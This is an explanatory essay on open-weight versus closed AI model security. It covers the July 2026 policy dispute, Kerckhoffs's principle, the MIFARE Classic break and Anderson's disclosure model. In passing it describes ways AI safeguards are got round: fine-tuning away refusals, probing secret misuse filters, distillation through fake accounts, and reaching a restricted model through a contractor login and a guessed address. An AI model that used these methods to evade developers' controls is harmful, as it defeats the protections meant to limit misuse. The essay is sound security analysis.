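# Are closed, well-funded AI platforms more secure than open release? Secrecy, investment and the publication of model weights

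## What is being secured, and the two arguments about it

AI developers release their models in two main ways. Some keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as a file that anyone can download, run and change. People in AI policy have long disputed which way is more secure. Those who favour closed models argue that a company that sells access can afford guards, monitoring and testing. Those who favour publication answer that secrecy is a weak defence and that open inspection has served ordinary software well. The dispute intensified in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, it approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Officials in Washington were by then weighing action against such models.

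### Weights, and who holds them

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or most versions of OpenAI's GPT, the file stays with the developer and its hosts, and everyone else sends requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* gives Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as examples.

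"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are released, even if the developer withholds the training data and code or attaches conditions of use. This matters for any argument borrowed from software, because a programmer can search source code for mistakes by reading it line by line, but cannot read a file of weights that way.

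Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to handle its own style of medical notes. Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed models have a similar problem when their developers let customers fine-tune them.

Distillation can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. Someone sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. This is a routine engineering method, and the dispute is over using it on a competitor without permission. As Shivam reports, Anthropic alleged in a letter to the US Senate Banking Committee of 10 June 2026 that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had opened about 25,000 fake accounts and put 28.8 million exchanges through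 Claude in six weeks. Alibaba denied it. The alleged figures work out to about 27 exchanges per account per day, which is plausible for one busy customer and suggests why a developer might struggle to spot the practice. A closed model can therefore lose part of its value even if nobody steals its weights.

### Four meanings of security

People in this debate use "security" to mean at least four different things, and a measure that improves one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

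Weight security means protecting a closed model's weights from theft and leaks. Only closed models need it, because anyone can already download an open model's weights. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do roughly what someone who downloads an open model can, including removing its refusals, but honest researchers and businesses gain nothing from the theft.

Preventing misuse means stopping people from using a model to do harm, such as writing malware or planning a biological attack. Developers rely on safeguards: trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. All of these except the trained refusals normally run on the developer's systems, so they don't apply when somebody runs the model on their own machine. Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models, including that developers cannot monitor their use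 or withdraw them after release. They acknowledge that a developer might arrange some monitoring with the commercial services that host open models, but not with someone who runs a copy at home.

A bank or clinic that uses a model has a different concern, the security of its own data and systems. Open-weight models have a clear advantage here because the user can keep everything in house, whereas the customer of a closed service has to send its records to another company's servers and trust how that company stores them. Kapoor and colleagues consider keeping data in house particularly important in fields such as healthcare and finance. But the clinic must then secure the machine that runs the model, and it may be worse at this than a large technology company.

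The last thing to secure is society's ability to defend itself. Hospitals, software maintainers and security firms need tools that match their attackers' and that keep working when a supplier fails or refuses. After an intrusion in July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to an open-weight model because closed services had blocked their analysis of the attack. Dependence on a few suppliers is also a danger in itself. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, attacks on computer processors that put many machines at risk because Intel and ARM-based chips were so widely used.

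Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Weight security no longer applies, control over misuse gets weaker, and the clinic's records get safer. Defenders and attackers both gain a tool, and whether society is better protected depends on which side benefits more. Anyone who asks whether the release was "secure" has to say which of these effects they mean, or how they weigh one against another.

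### The two arguments

The case for closed, well-funded platforms, here called the investment argument, has three premises:

1. A developer that keeps its weights closed can charge for access, and so earns more than it would by publishing them.
2. The developer spends a good part of this revenue on security: finding flaws, limiting access, detecting intruders and repairing damage.
3. This spending protects people better than openness would.

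If all three premises hold, closed and profitable platforms are more secure than open release. One weakness is that a company able to pay for security may not do so. It has reason to spend only up to the loss it expects to bear itself, and part of the damage from a breach falls on other people. The meaning of the last premise also depends on the kind of security in question. Protecting weights takes guards and access controls, which cost money, so richer companies may plausibly do it better. But a published model has no secret file to guard, so "better than openness" has to mean that a guarded model leads to less harm overall than a published one, which budget figures alone cannot show.

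The rival case, here the transparency argument, also has three premises:

1. Closed models rely on obscurity, that is, on an attacker's ignorance of how they work, in place of controls that would hold if the attacker knew.
2. Outsiders who can inspect a model find flaws that its developer has missed.
3. Somebody then fixes the flaws, and the fix reaches the people at risk.

The conclusion is that open models become more secure over time and closed ones stay fragile. The argument draws on the example of open-source software. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition formed in July 2026, makes this case on its website. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* holds that open source earned its place in the economy more by being observable than by being free. The argument has an older root in Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything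 about it except the key is public. The first premise assumes an answer to whether a closed model's weights are more like the key or the design.

The last premise matters more than it seems to. Users of ordinary software usually want a flaw repaired because it endangers them. But when the flaw is that a model will help with an attack, the person running a downloaded copy may want to keep the flaw. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The comparison with software holds much better for flaws that endanger the user, such as a hidden weakness in a model that a bank has adopted.

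The two arguments are compatible. Revenue could pay for good security, and outside inspection could still find flaws that paid staff overlook. Both arguments could also fail, because a rich company might underspend on security and volunteers might never look for flaws.

### Money and openness are separate axes

Much of the confusion comes from comparing a rich company that keeps its models closed with a poor project that publishes them. The two differ in both funding and openness, so the comparison cannot show which one accounts for a difference in security. There are also rich developers that publish their models and poor ones that keep them closed.

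| | Well funded | Poorly funded |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Claude, from Anthropic | NovelAI's image generator at its launch in 2022, from a small company that sold subscriptions |
| **Open-weight** | Nemotron, from the chip maker NVIDIA; Muse Glimmer, from Meta | Pythia, from EleutherAI, a research group that began with volunteers |

Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. NVIDIA and Meta are among the richest companies in the world, and both have released American open-weight models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. NVIDIA says in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* that it publishes datasets and training techniques for Nemotron as well as weights.

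One would compare Claude with Nemotron to learn what secrecy adds, since both have well-funded developers, and Nemotron with Pythia to learn what money adds. Funding belongs to the organisation, but openness can differ between its models. Google, for example, would fit in both rows of the table, since it sells closed Gemini models and gives Gemma away.

The axes are separate but related. The investment argument's first premise is that closing a model brings in money, which is plausible for a company with nothing else to sell. NVIDIA, however, earns its money from chips and can use it to pay for testing open models. But no publisher, however rich, can recall weights once they are released. A small company that closes its model gets the secrecy whether or not it can afford to guard the weights.

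### The dispute of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of NVIDIA, used his first post on X to share an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter launched with 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Within two weeks the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to the newsletter essay *Cui Bono*.

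Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access for start-ups, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one supplier. On security, Microsoft and the other signatories first conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then made a version of the transparency argument, saying that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them creates single points of failure. They wrote that open-source software had shown that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity". They asked for protections based on demonstrated harms rather than on an assumption that closed systems are safer. They did not address the investment argument, including whether closed developers spend their revenue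 on security or how well they spend it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. Many people had taken his company's missing signature as support for a ban, but he said Anthropic had never advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than the United States, and he considered the publication of weights irrelevant to that danger. His secondary fear was that powerful models would be misused or misbehave. He thought open weights might carry a higher risk of this, since it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. Even so, he said, banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures: tighter controls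 on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years to make and distribute.

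The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories wrote only that transparency "can" be more secure and that AI safety "may" depend on wider testing, so he was partly answering a stronger claim than theirs. Their remaining disagreement is about timing and proof. The signatories wanted restrictions to wait for demonstrated harm, while Amodei wanted tests first. His argument is stronger where a model is capable enough to do grave damage, because a developer who discovers the harm after publication cannot take the model back. For weaker models the signatories' rule carries little risk, and Amodei would exempt those models too.

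Like the signatories, Amodei never made the investment argument, that revenue from closed access pays for better security. His case rests on control after release, which a company with little money would also have if its model were closed.

On the same day as his reply, NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop and share open security tools for AI. Cybersecurity Dive counted 37 founding companies, and by 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. Google and OpenAI, which had signed the letter, did not join at launch. In its launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, NVIDIA rejected the idea "that secrecy alone is safety" and wrote that the world needs both closed and open models. It argued that security depends on the whole system around a model, including identity checks, permissions and logs, and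 not just on whether its weights are published. The alliance still saw a use for some secrecy, and one of its first proposals was an exchange, called SAFE, that would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses confidentially.

The US government adopted little of what Amodei had asked for on testing. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing frontier models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cited American press reports, the framework was voluntary and covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities; American open-weight models were exempt unless their abilities later rose sharply. US officials had still not restricted Chinese open-weight models in November, when, according to Hindustan Times, they were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose that they use them.

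### Who gains from each position

Both camps have commercial interests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depend on closed access, and a free model of nearly equal quality puts pressure on their prices. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Critics did not believe him. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reported that on 22 November Yann LeCun, the former head of AI at Meta, accused Amodei of always "hyping the dangers" to get open models outlawed. Amodei's actual proposals also benefit his company, though less crudely than a ban would. *Cui Bono* points out that chip controls and action against distillation protect closed developers'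 investment in training.

The letter's supporters also gain commercially. A business that downloads a free model still has to buy or rent machines to run it. The August copy of the list of signatories includes the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, the server makers Dell, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and cloud computing sellers such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Palantir, another signatory, had announced weeks earlier that it would build custom open-weight models with NVIDIA for American government agencies. Many of the start-ups on the list buy AI by the unit and would like it cheaper. NVIDIA had a further stake because Amodei's first measure was aimed at chip sales to China. An opinion column in Mint, *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*, described Amodei's whole reply as an attempt to turn the White House's anger towards NVIDIA.

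Interests of this kind are a reason to check a claim, but they cannot show that it is false. In October 2026 Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, told Bloomberg TV that open models carry an inherently higher risk. Centrum.cz's *Ředitel Anthropic varuje před open source AI modely* noted his employer's obvious interest in saying so, but also that OpenAI had made much the same point in the documentation of its own open-weight models: once the weights are out, the developer can no longer rely on central safeguards or take back access.

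## Security through obscurity and legitimate secrets

Security can reasonably depend on some kinds of secret but not others. A bank reasonably relies on thieves not knowing the combination to its vault, but most people would think less of a bank that left the vault open and relied on thieves not finding the building. The first objection in the transparency argument is that closed models rely on an attacker's ignorance. That objection has to be about the kind of secret involved, because an objection to all secrets would also rule out almost every lock in use.

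Security through obscurity means relying on the wrong kind of secret, such as how a system works or where it is. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, note that the phrase sometimes refers specifically to obscurity as the main protection rather than one measure among many. They call such reliance risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst.

A system does not depend on obscurity if an attacker with a complete description of it, including its addresses, still cannot get in without the passwords and keys. This is true even if the system's owner has published nothing about it.

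### Why a key is a better secret than a design

The idea behind this check goes back to *La cryptographie militaire*, an article that the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published in a French military journal in 1883. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that armies could use to send messages by telegraph. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Another was that users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it easily. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws a general lesson from these two, that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

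If an army's messages are safe only while the design of its cipher machine stays secret, then when the enemy captures a machine, the army must design a new one, build it and get it to every post in the middle of a war. If the messages' safety depends on the key alone, headquarters only has to send out a new key.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow it should assume that an enemy knows how their system works, but they don't have to publish the design. An army can follow the principle while keeping its machines under guard.

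Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), included open design among their eight principles for protecting computers. Under this principle, the design should not be secret, and protection should come from keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. They argued that reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that a sceptical user can check that it is good enough for the purpose, and that it is unrealistic to expect a widely distributed system to stay secret.

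A good secret is small, hard to guess, known to few people and easy to replace. Some passwords are too easy to guess. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which might be enough against somebody typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would get through them in under half a second. A random 128-bit key fits in 16 bytes, yet a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every possible key. A design usually has none of these properties. Engineers, suppliers and repairers all have to know parts of it, anyone who buys the product can take it apart, and changing it means replacing every copy.

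### How the MIFARE Classic card failed

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card introduced in the 1990s. Transport operators and employers bought it in enormous numbers, and London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart used it. When a passenger holds the card to a gate, the card and the reader use a cipher called Crypto-1 to prove to each other that they have the same key. NXP, the Dutch company that made the chip, kept the cipher secret.

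In December 2007 Karsten Nohl, Henryk Plötz and a hacker known as Starbug told a conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed much of the cipher. They had dissolved the plastic to reach the chip, polished the chip down layer by layer, photographed each layer under a microscope and traced the circuit. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen recovered the cipher in 2008 by sending chosen messages to cards and readers and studying the responses.

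The cipher was weak. Its key had 48 bits, or about 281 trillion possible values, and a machine testing a billion a second could try them all in a little over three days. The Nijmegen researchers found a much faster attack. At each step the cipher's output depended on only 20 of the 48 bits in its internal register, all in odd-numbered positions, which let them split the problem into much smaller ones. They could recover a key from one or two exchanges with a genuine reader in less than a second on an ordinary computer. An attacker with the key could clone a card, or spend its balance and then restore it.

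NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the researchers from publishing. The court refused in July 2008, reasoning that the company's losses came from selling a flawed chip and not from the article about it. Operators needed new cards and, in many places, new readers, because the same attack would recover any new keys they issued. NXP built the replacement chip, MIFARE Plus, around AES, a cipher that cryptographers had examined in a public competition.

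Secrecy was only partly to blame. NXP's data sheets gave the length of the key, so a careful buyer could have objected to it. Secrecy also protected the card for more than a decade, because nobody could search for keys without knowing the cipher. But it hid the flaw that cut the attack from days to under a second, and buyers kept installing the card throughout that time without knowing how insecure it was.

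### What obscurity is good for

Hiding a design makes an attack harder, as Hall and colleagues accept. If a company builds in the best protection it can and then keeps the design secret, attackers have to find out how the system works before they can look for a flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that outside measures "such as contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can supply some of the protection a system needs. People used to military security have long argued for keeping even a sound design secret, because an intruder who has to explore is more likely to get caught.

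An online article also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle* reproduces a wartime example from the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine were delayed because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. Bellovin saw nothing wrong with keeping such a detail secret as long as nobody relied on the secrecy. The outcome supports his view, since the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski correctly guessed that the Germans had wired the keys in alphabetical order.

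This kind of protection can disappear all at once. Nohl's group needed skill, patience and a microscope to work out the MIFARE cipher, but once the design was public, other attackers could skip that work. With a sound cipher, an attacker who steals one operator's key still has to start again on the next operator's. It is also hard to predict how long obscurity will delay an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a designer can calculate how long it takes to try every password, but cannot reliably estimate how long someone will take to find a mistake in a program.

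Obscurity is a reasonable extra layer of security when the other controls would hold without it, but it also hides the system from people who might have reported a flaw.

### What kind of secret model weights are

Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as a wall around something valuable, with a door and a guard who checks whether each visitor is allowed to enter. They compared information to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take them. The diamonds are the asset, the combination is the key, and the vault's construction is the design. Kerckhoffs's principle is that the vault should hold even if thieves have studied its plans, which does not imply that the bank should give away the diamonds.

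A closed developer keeps model weights private because they are what it wants to protect, just as Kerckhoffs's general wanted to protect the contents of his messages. The developer breaches Kerckhoffs's principle if it protects the weights with controls that would fail once an attacker understood them, but not simply by keeping the weights private. The first premise of the transparency argument, that closed models rely on obscurity, is therefore false in general, though it may be true of a particular company.

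Supporters of closed models sometimes make the opposite mistake of treating weights as a kind of key, although the two have little in common apart from being secret.

| | Key | Design | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role** | Shows who may enter | Does the guarding | Are what the guard protects |
| **Size** | 16 bytes for a 128-bit key | A circuit, a program or a set of plans | About a terabyte for a trillion weights at one byte each |
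| **Can outsiders work it out?** | Not in practice, if it is random | Often, by studying a copy | Not the file itself, though distillation can copy some of its ability |
| **Who holds it** | As few as one person or device | Builders, suppliers and often buyers | Every group of machines that serves the model |
| **After a leak** | The owner issues a new one | The owner redesigns and replaces every copy | The leaked copy goes on working |

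A company can keep a cryptographic key inside a tamper-resistant chip that uses the key without revealing it, but it cannot earn money from model weights locked away like that. To serve customers, it has to load the weights into the memory of many machines, often in data centres that belong to someone else, and it needs more machines as sales grow. This complicates the investment argument, because earning the revenue that pays for security also puts the weights in more places. The size of the file helps a little, since a terabyte takes time to move and a company that limits outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing a theft.

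The last row of the table matters most. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed how reliably detecting a breach can sometimes substitute for preventing it. An army that knows the enemy has its battle plan can draw up another, which makes the stolen one worthless. Training a new model does not stop a stolen one from working. By Kerckhoffs's standard, weights are therefore a bad secret to depend on, because the owner cannot replace them in this way. This is a reason to guard them heavily and plan for their loss, but a poor reason to publish them, since publication makes that loss immediate and certain.

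The classification is unclear for two reasons. First, trained refusals sit in the same file as the model's abilities, so the weights contain part of a protective mechanism as well as the asset. Anyone who has the file can train the refusals away, so a developer that relied on them after a theft would fail Kerckhoffs's test. Second, an engineer in ordinary security can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, but Hall and colleagues argue that this boundary is unclear in AI generally because a model's behaviour comes from its training data.

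The classification also depends on whose security is in question. Suppose a bank uses a closed model to decide which payments look fraudulent. The weights are an asset to the developer, but the model is part of the bank's security mechanism, and its design is secret. The bank is then like the sceptical user who wants to check that a mechanism is adequate but can't. So the developer may be right to keep the weights private even though the bank is right to want them opened, or at least inspected by someone it trusts.

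### Three hard cases

A developer can keep its weights private but publish how it guards them. For example, it might disclose that two employees must approve any copy, that staff log in with hardware keys, and that the system records every access and limits outgoing traffic. Attackers would then know the controls but still lack the credentials. If the controls work as described, the developer relies only on legitimate secrets, and outsiders can point out gaps. A developer that has the same controls but publishes nothing is initially just as secure, but its customers cannot tell it apart from one with weak or no controls.

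Keeping a misuse filter secret is harder to justify. The filter is a mechanism, and secrecy helps protect it, because someone with a copy could try thousands of wordings in private until one got through, without risking an account. By the strict test, this is security through obscurity. Hall and colleagues partly excuse it on the grounds that developers often build a model's guardrails around a metric, a score that stands in for what they want, and people can game a score more easily once they know how it works. They see no good parallel in traditional security, but antivirus software seems fairly close. Its makers keep some of their detection rules secret for the same reason and have been in an arms race with malware writers for decades.

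Attackers can gradually learn how a secret filter behaves, because anyone with an account can send it requests and see which ones it blocks. The developer should expect this and have other defenses, such as monitoring and account bans. It can also show testers the filter's rules in confidence and ask them to get past it. If the filter fails as soon as the testers know how it works, its protection depended mostly on secrecy.

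A developer might also put an unannounced model on a server at an address it has told only a few people. Keeping the address secret hardly matters if the server checks whether each visitor may use the model. Otherwise the address serves as a password, and usually a poor one, because people paste addresses into emails, computers record them in logs, and companies tend to name things in patterns that outsiders can guess.

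### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

According to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks and offered it only to selected organisations, to help them strengthen their defences. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and other outlets largely repeat its story, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

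The group met on Discord, a chat service, and looked for information about unreleased AI models. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that it tried several ways in before getting access through an outside vendor. The group succeeded partly because one member had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group also guessed where the model was, using the format Anthropic had used for earlier models and details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI.

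The group reportedly used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access had gone further. It did not say which check had failed, so dividing the blame requires some inference.

If the server had checked whether this contractor was allowed to use this particular model, it would have refused the group access even if Anthropic had printed the model's address in its announcement. If the address had been long and random but the server had still let in anyone with a contractor's login, the guess would have failed, but everyone entitled to use the model would have had to keep the address secret. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, thought that thousands of people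 at about 40 companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

Most of the failure was therefore weak access control. Saltzer and Schroeder said that a system should check every request for authority and that each user should have only the access the job requires. They also warned that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, as the contractor was. The need to guess suggests that the contractor had no permission to use Mythos. If the contractor did have permission, one person's access served a whole chat group, which is also a failure of access control. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the group had found a general gap in the checks rather than just making one lucky guess.

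The rest of the protection came from keeping the model's location secret. The location followed a pattern that outsiders could learn, and its secrecy seems to have been the last barrier between a contractor's login and a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release widely. Changing the naming pattern would have been easy, but it would only have delayed a group that was already inside the vendor's system and willing to keep trying.

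Detection also appears to have been weak. The group reportedly still had access two weeks after it got in, and Anthropic's statement referred to a report of the intrusion rather than an alarm of its own. But the group only had use of the model, which Anthropic could end by shutting off the login. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had copied the weights.

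## When disclosure helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Keeping a design secret slows attackers down, but it also slows down outsiders who might find a flaw and report it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued that under ideal conditions the two effects are equal, so a system is just as secure open as closed. He first made the argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005).

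Anderson wanted people to use his result to look for the ideal conditions that fail in practice, but some people took it to mean that openness makes no practical difference. He compared it to a theorem about auctions, which holds that under ideal conditions a seller earns the same on average from any well-behaved type of auction. Real auctions of mobile phone licences raised huge sums in Britain and Denmark but very little in the Netherlands and Austria, and people can start to explain the difference by asking which of the theorem's conditions failed.

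### Why the two effects can cancel

People who build safety-critical software have long known that a large program will not run for 100,000 hours between failures unless someone has tested it for at least that long. Testers find the most common bugs within minutes, but once those are fixed, the remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find. Anderson uses the standard result that after t hours of testing, a program fails at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate. He applies the formula to security flaws by treating an attacker's search as more testing.

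Because programmers fix each bug that testers find, the failure rate falls over time. The rate at time t therefore cannot be higher than the average up to then, which is the number of bugs found so far divided by t. It could be much lower. It stays close to K/t only if the bugs vary enormously in how hard they are to find, with about as many that turn up once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as once in 10,000 to 100,000. Anderson supports this in an appendix with a sketch rather than a full proof. The formula in the body of his paper leaves out a factor. It adds up the chances that each bug is still present, which gives the number of bugs left, not the failure rate. The appendix has the correct formula, and K/t follows from it.

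Suppose outsiders take λ times as long to find each bug when a company hides its code. Let K be 1, and let outsiders test the program for 100,000 hours. If the code is open, an attacker can then expect to search for about 100,000 hours before finding a flaw. If the code is closed and λ is 10, the testers find only as many bugs as they would have in 10,000 hours with the code. Someone with the code could then find one of the remaining bugs in about 10,000 hours, but an attacker without it works ten times more slowly and so also needs about 100,000 hours.

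The factors cancel only because the failure rate is proportional to 1/t. If it were proportional to 1/t², closing the code would make the system λ times easier to attack. If testing hardly lowered it, closing the code would make the system almost λ times harder to attack, because the company would lose little by doing without outside help. The evidence that Anderson cites does not settle which of these relationships is right. Eric Rescorla, who studied databases of vulnerabilities, found that the rate of discovery declined very slowly, which fits K/t, but his data were also consistent with no decline, which would favour secrecy.

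### Where the ideal conditions fail

Anderson's result also requires enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, bugs that are independent, testers who find them at random, and programmers who fix them immediately. He listed 14 ways real systems may upset the balance, and they do not all favour the same side.

Some of them concern timing. After a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the code of Linux, an open-source operating system, to see whether it is vulnerable, but checking the closed code of Windows may take much longer. Repairs are slow too. One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and customers often put off installing updates that might stop a critical system from working. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch. Opening the code also costs the vendor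 money at first, because outside testers find more bugs for its staff to fix, even though the product ends up no more reliable than if the code had stayed closed.

Open and closed projects may also differ in K and t. Programmers may write more carefully when strangers will read their code, and commercial deadlines can make good programmers careless. Companies also tend to add features faster, and most bugs are in new code. But a paid team is easier to coordinate than volunteers, who may leave the work to each other. Hostile testers find more bugs than evaluators paid by the vendor, and a product can attract such testers suddenly. When Sky-TV scrambled the channel that showed Star Trek in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system.

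Anderson used the formula to compare Windows with Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it should have had far more testing and been far more reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or better testing. Roger Needham, who headed Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, replied in *Security and open source* that the number of reported bugs is a poor measure of security, which undermines any such comparison.

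Needham also doubted that statistics about ordinary bugs apply to security. Users can work around a library that gets the square root of 2 wrong, but some people will try to trigger a security bug on other people's computers. He pointed out that security bugs often sit in dull code that nobody reads unless paid to. Microsoft had let many more outsiders read its source code, but they were not the ones finding the bugs. Needham worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in this conclusion, but Anderson reported a similar worry. Attackers can concentrate on one part of a system, while defenders have to protect all of it. Volunteers are unlikely to study the smartcard drivers in Linux, for example, as closely as an enemy government might.

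Anderson considered rare bugs a bigger problem for defenders. If a system has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours, an attacker needs only one and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance of having fixed the one that the attacker finds is about one in a thousand. Rescorla concluded that publishing and fixing flaws might do net harm, since patched systems become hardly any safer and unpatched ones become trivial to attack.

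That conclusion depends on the bugs being independent. When they are related, one discovery can lead to many others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about twenty years, and few people outside the industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Related bugs can also help defenders, who can build tools against a whole class of mistakes.

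The remaining conditions on Anderson's list mostly affect whether vendors fix what people report. He had known vendors that kept quiet about flaws until television coverage forced them to act, and one that used up its notice period arguing about which department was to blame. He did not claim to know how all these effects add up, and suggested comparing programs that had split into an open and a closed version.

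### Secrecy multiplies in-house testing

The cancellation depends on outsiders doing all the testing. But a company's own testers can see the code even when it is closed, which matters for the claim that closed, well-funded developers are more secure. The following extension of Anderson's model uses made-up figures to illustrate this and is not part of his paper.

Suppose in-house testers spend T hours on a system and outside testers spend U hours. If the system is open, all the hours count in full, and attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(T + U), where K is a constant. If it is closed, outside testers and attackers both work λ times more slowly. The outside testers' U hours then count as only U/λ, and attackers find flaws at a rate of K divided by λ(T + U/λ), which simplifies to K/(λT + U).

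With K = 1, λ = 10 and 50,000 hours of outside testing, an attacker needs roughly this many hours to find a flaw:

| | 50,000 hours in-house | 1,000 hours in-house |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | 550,000 | 60,000 |
| **Open** | 100,000 | 51,000 |

Closing the heavily tested system makes it five and a half times harder to attack, but closing the lightly tested one makes it less than a fifth harder. If a company does no testing of its own, secrecy gains it nothing, as in Anderson's original result. In this model, secrecy therefore multiplies the effect of investment but does not replace it. A well-tested open system is safer than a poorly tested closed one, at 100,000 hours compared with 60,000.

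An open system can catch up if it attracts enough outside testers. The heavily tested system would need 500,000 hours of outside testing instead of 50,000, while the lightly tested one would need only 59,000. Openness is therefore a poor choice for a company with many good testers of its own, unless publication attracts much more outside help.

Anderson thought that outside testing of a large commercial product would soon outweigh in-house testing, even with λ as high as 100. His view is plausible for mass-market software. Thirty employees who each test for 160 hours a month put in 28,800 hours in six months. If λ is 10, 20,000 outside testers match the value of that work after about 14 hours each. But only people who look for flaws and report them count towards U. A chatbot may have millions of users, but a user who asks it for recipes does little to test whether it will help with a cyberattack,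 and one who finds that it will may not report it.

The advantage of secrecy also depends heavily on λ. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, so a value of 10 favours the closed system. If λ is 4, the heavily tested closed system takes 250,000 hours to attack. AI tools that could easily read compiled programs, or infer how a hidden system works from its behaviour, would lower λ further. At λ = 1, the closed system would be no harder to attack than the open one, at 100,000 hours.

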